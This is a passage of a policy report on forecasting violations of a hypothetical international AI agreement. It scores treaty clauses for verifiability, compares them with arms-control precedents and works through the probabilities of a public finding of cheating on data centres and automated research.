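### A score for treaty design

Researchers have tried to measure how thoroughly treaties provide for checking. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 arms control agreements a composite verification score from 0 to 100. It combines six variables:

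- the number of ways of checking compliance
- how much inspectors may see
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or a party can delay or refuse them
- provisions on national technical means
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

The first two variables have a weight of 2.0, and automatic inspections and stages covered have a weight of 1.5. The other two have lower weights because the team regarded them as institutional arrangements that do not directly verify anything.

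| Agreement | Score | Known violations |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | None established |
| New START | 56.84 | None established |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | One alleged, after inspections ended |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | None before the American exit |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 18.82 | Two established |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | None established |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | None established |

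The score measures what a treaty provides for and is not based on data about violations. Two of the three lowest-scoring treaties in the table have no established violator, probably because they required little. The INF Treaty has a single score covering both its 13 years with inspectors and its 18 years without them. The Antarctic Treaty scores below the BWC, although it lets its main parties inspect any station on the continent and the BWC has no inspectors.

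The weights are also a choice. A treaty that scores 80 on access and 20 on national technical means would average 50 with equal weights, and so would a treaty with the reverse scores. If access counted double, the first would get 60 and the second 40. The team built an online tool that lets users change the weights and see how the rankings change. The scores come from a two-day research sprint that the Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026, and they have not been peer reviewed.

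A forecaster can use the score to describe how much checking a treaty promises. It can't supply a violation rate.

### Five questions to ask of each clause

The scoring sheet below is original to this report and untested. Each clause gets a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of five questions.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Rarely | Only some breaches | Usually |
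| Can an observer separate permitted from forbidden activity? | Only by knowing its purpose | With close inspection | On sight |
| What access do inspectors have? | None | Declared sites | Suspect sites too |
| Would discovery come before the cheat gets what it wants? | Usually too late | Perhaps | Usually in time |
| Would anyone make a public accusation? | Unlikely | Depends on politics | Likely |

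The five scores should stay separate, because a high score on one question can't make up for a zero on another. For example, excellent access achieves little if no government will act on what inspectors find. The pattern of scores helps a forecaster pick similar past cases and estimate how quickly a violation would be detected.

A data centre's visibility depends mostly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can detect most sites with the computing capacity of 10,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts, if nobody tries to hide them. Such a site has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. The chillers at a site a tenth of that size look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

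The estimate changes if a state can conceal a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The example run at the compute threshold needed about 29,000 chips, which is within that range. Their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites than that program was.

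Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast AI chips with sarin, which has no civilian use. An AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than just check, as a chemical inspector can, whether a substance is present.

A forecaster should count on inspectors having access only once governments have agreed to it. Wan and colleagues studied 128 agreements and counted 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Before negotiations finish, a forecaster should therefore give considerable weight to the possibility that the final text will not provide for inspectors.

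The time a country needs to catch up by cheating can shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips, so a secret project moves faster the later it starts. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years.

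In Gan's example, a country that cheats successfully gains 0.7 compared with complying, and one caught in time loses 1.5. Monitoring therefore deters cheating only if the chance of catching it in time is at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 per cent. Monitoring that just reaches 32 per cent over 12 months has only a 17 per cent chance of discovering cheating over 5.7 months, which is too low to deter it. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and assumes that even a temporary lead is decisive. In the model, the country that was ahead still reaches the final milestone first, so the threat looks smaller if only that milestone matters.

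The last question is whether politics will keep governments from acting on a suspected breach. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspected state has a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation first. In an agreement between the United States and China, neither side needs a patron, but either might overlook a breach to protect the rest of the relationship.

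### Matching the clauses to past cases

The scores below assume that inspectors may visit declared data centres but may not search elsewhere, and that nobody inspects research or cyber operations.

| Clause | Visible | Separable | Access | In time | Accusation | Closest past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare large data centres | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | American–Soviet missile treaties; chemical weapons declarations |
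| 2. No undeclared large training runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Original nuclear safeguards; Threshold Test Ban Treaty |
| 3. Carry out evaluations as reported | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | North Korea's plutonium declaration |
| 4. Limit automated AI research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | BWC |
| 5. Refrain from specified cyber uses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Cyber promises of 2015; gas attacks |

Like a missile silo or the Krasnoyarsk radar, a large data centre stays in one place and takes a long time to build. The six bilateral treaties between Washington and Moscow in the combined record cover about 260 party-years, with one established violation (the radar) and one alleged (the 9M729 missile). Counting both, the chance that at least one of two parties would start a violation within five years is about 7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 24. The chemical declarations are less reassuring,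 since two of the eight states that declared stocks kept some back.

A secret training run is more like enriching uranium at an undeclared plant. If half of all violations are discovered within nine years, the median lag for nuclear cases, the chance of discovery is about 7 per cent a year, or 2 per cent during a 100-day run. Runs close to the compute threshold could cause disputes like the one over Soviet test yields.

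The best comparison for the third clause depends on what inspectors can test. A sealed test of a model with a verified fingerprint might expose a false report as quickly as samples exposed North Korea's false declaration. If a government hands over only a written report, the BWC's declarations are a better comparison.

The BWC may be too favourable a comparison for the fourth clause. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no way to reliably find clusters that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project would need more chips as it approached a useful result, which would make it easier to detect.

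People could also reveal such a project. Scher estimates that the relevant researchers number in the thousands or tens of thousands. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Some of them might report a breach by their own employer. No comparable group has come forward in China, so a forecaster might assign a higher chance of discovery to American violations than to Chinese ones. Fewer people will know about such a project if AI systems take over the research.

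The promises of 2015 are a close match for a clause on cyber operations. They have led to many accusations of violations, but no neutral body has ruled on any of them. As with gas on the battlefield, the attacker also keeps what it gained.

It's better to write down the criteria for choosing cases before seeing how the cases turned out, because anyone who chooses afterwards can produce almost any rate. For the Uppsala sprint, Josephine Schwab kept only agreements made since 1963 that concern nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and include the United States, Russia or China. Among the 12 treaties in the combined record, those criteria exclude only the Geneva Protocol, but leaving it out lowers the share of unchecked treaties with an established violator from two in three to one in two.

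### A forecast with a deadline

Suppose the agreement takes effect on 1 January 2028, and a forecaster is asked whether there will be a public finding of a violation by the end of 2032. A public finding is an official accusation backed by published evidence. The forecaster compares the clause on automated research, which nobody inspects, with the clause on large data centres.

The first input is the chance that either party violates the clause. In the example, this is 10 per cent for data centres. The missile treaties suggest about 7 per cent, and the rest allows for undetected violations. For automated research, the chance is 30 per cent, three times as high, which is near the middle of the plausible range of one to six times for unverified treaties.

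The second input is h, the chance each year that an existing violation leads to a public finding. The two established BWC violations took nine and 17 years to become known. If half of such violations come to light within 13 years, the average of those two, h is about 5 per cent. The example uses 40 per cent for data centres, which means that half of all hidden sites would come to light within about 16 months. That rate is optimistic, because the Krasnoyarsk radar took three to five years, but analysts now have better satellites and could also use chip sales records.

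If a violation starts on the first day, the chance of a finding within T years is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

| | Automated research | Large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation | 30% | 10% |
| Yearly chance of discovery, h | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of discovery within five years | 22.6% | 92.2% |
| Chance of a violation and a public finding | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Chance of a violation that stays hidden | 23.2% | 0.8% |

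A party is three times as likely to violate the research clause as the data centre clause, but a public finding of cheating by 2032 is more likely under the data centre clause. A forecaster who used the probability of a public finding as the probability of cheating would underestimate cheating on automated research by a factor of more than four.

After five years without a finding of violation, the chance that a party is violating the research clause would fall only from 30 to about 25 per cent, while the chance for the data-centre clause would fall from 10 per cent to less than 1.

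Some forecasting questions require an established violation, not just an accusation. After Washington's public accusation, Moscow took almost six years to admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty, and it took eight years to admit to the biological programme. If only half of all findings led to an admission or an international ruling before the deadline, the two forecasts would fall to 3.4 and 4.6 per cent.

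The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Public finding, automated research | Public finding, large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Deadline after one year | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Deadline after ten years | 12.0% | 9.9% |
| Research violations twice as easy to discover (h = 10%) | 12.3% | 9.2% |
| Hidden data centres as slow to find as the Krasnoyarsk radar (h = 16%) | 6.8% | 5.8% |
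| Violation equally likely to start in any of the five years | 4.2% | 7.2% |
| 2% chance of a false finding if both parties comply | 8.2% | 11.0% |

Three of these changes reverse the order of the two clauses, though none affects how likely a party is to cheat. The deadline, the chance of discovery and sometimes the wording of the question therefore deserve as much attention as the violation rate.

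### When to leave the base rate

AI differs from weapons in ways that may justify moving away from past rates. Before adjusting them, a forecaster should identify which input the difference changes and check that the chosen cases don't already reflect it. For example, AI research has both civilian and military uses, but so does biology. A forecaster who matches the fourth clause to the BWC and then lowers h again because of dual use counts the same difficulty twice.

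The speed of change is a better reason for an adjustment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. If the compute needed for a given model halved each year, work that took 100,000 chips would take 12,500 after three years, close to the size at which satellites start to miss data centres. If the yearly chance of finding a relevant site fell from 40 per cent to 30, 20, 10 and then 5, the chance of discovery over five years would be 71 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if the yearly chance stayed at 40. The forecast of a public finding would fall from 9.2 to 7.1 per cent.

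The concentration of the chip industry is a reason to adjust in the other direction. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips and three companies make the fast memory they need. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Weapons inspectors have rarely had such a good starting inventory. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, more than 30 times the number in the example run.

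Recruiting inspectors could be harder for an AI treaty than it was for weapons treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap could lower h for the second and third clauses, which need inspectors who understand how developers train and test models.

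The largest adjustment may be for the temptation to cheat. A government that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have more to gain from cheating than most past violators did. A forecaster could allow for this by doubling the odds of a violation, which raises the chance from 10 to 18 per cent for data centres and from 30 to 46 per cent for automated research. The chance of a public finding would then be about 17 per cent for data centres and 10 per cent for automated research. Doubling is a guess, so the forecaster should record it separately from the base rate and look for evidence that a government expects a permanent lead in what it says and spends before it signs.
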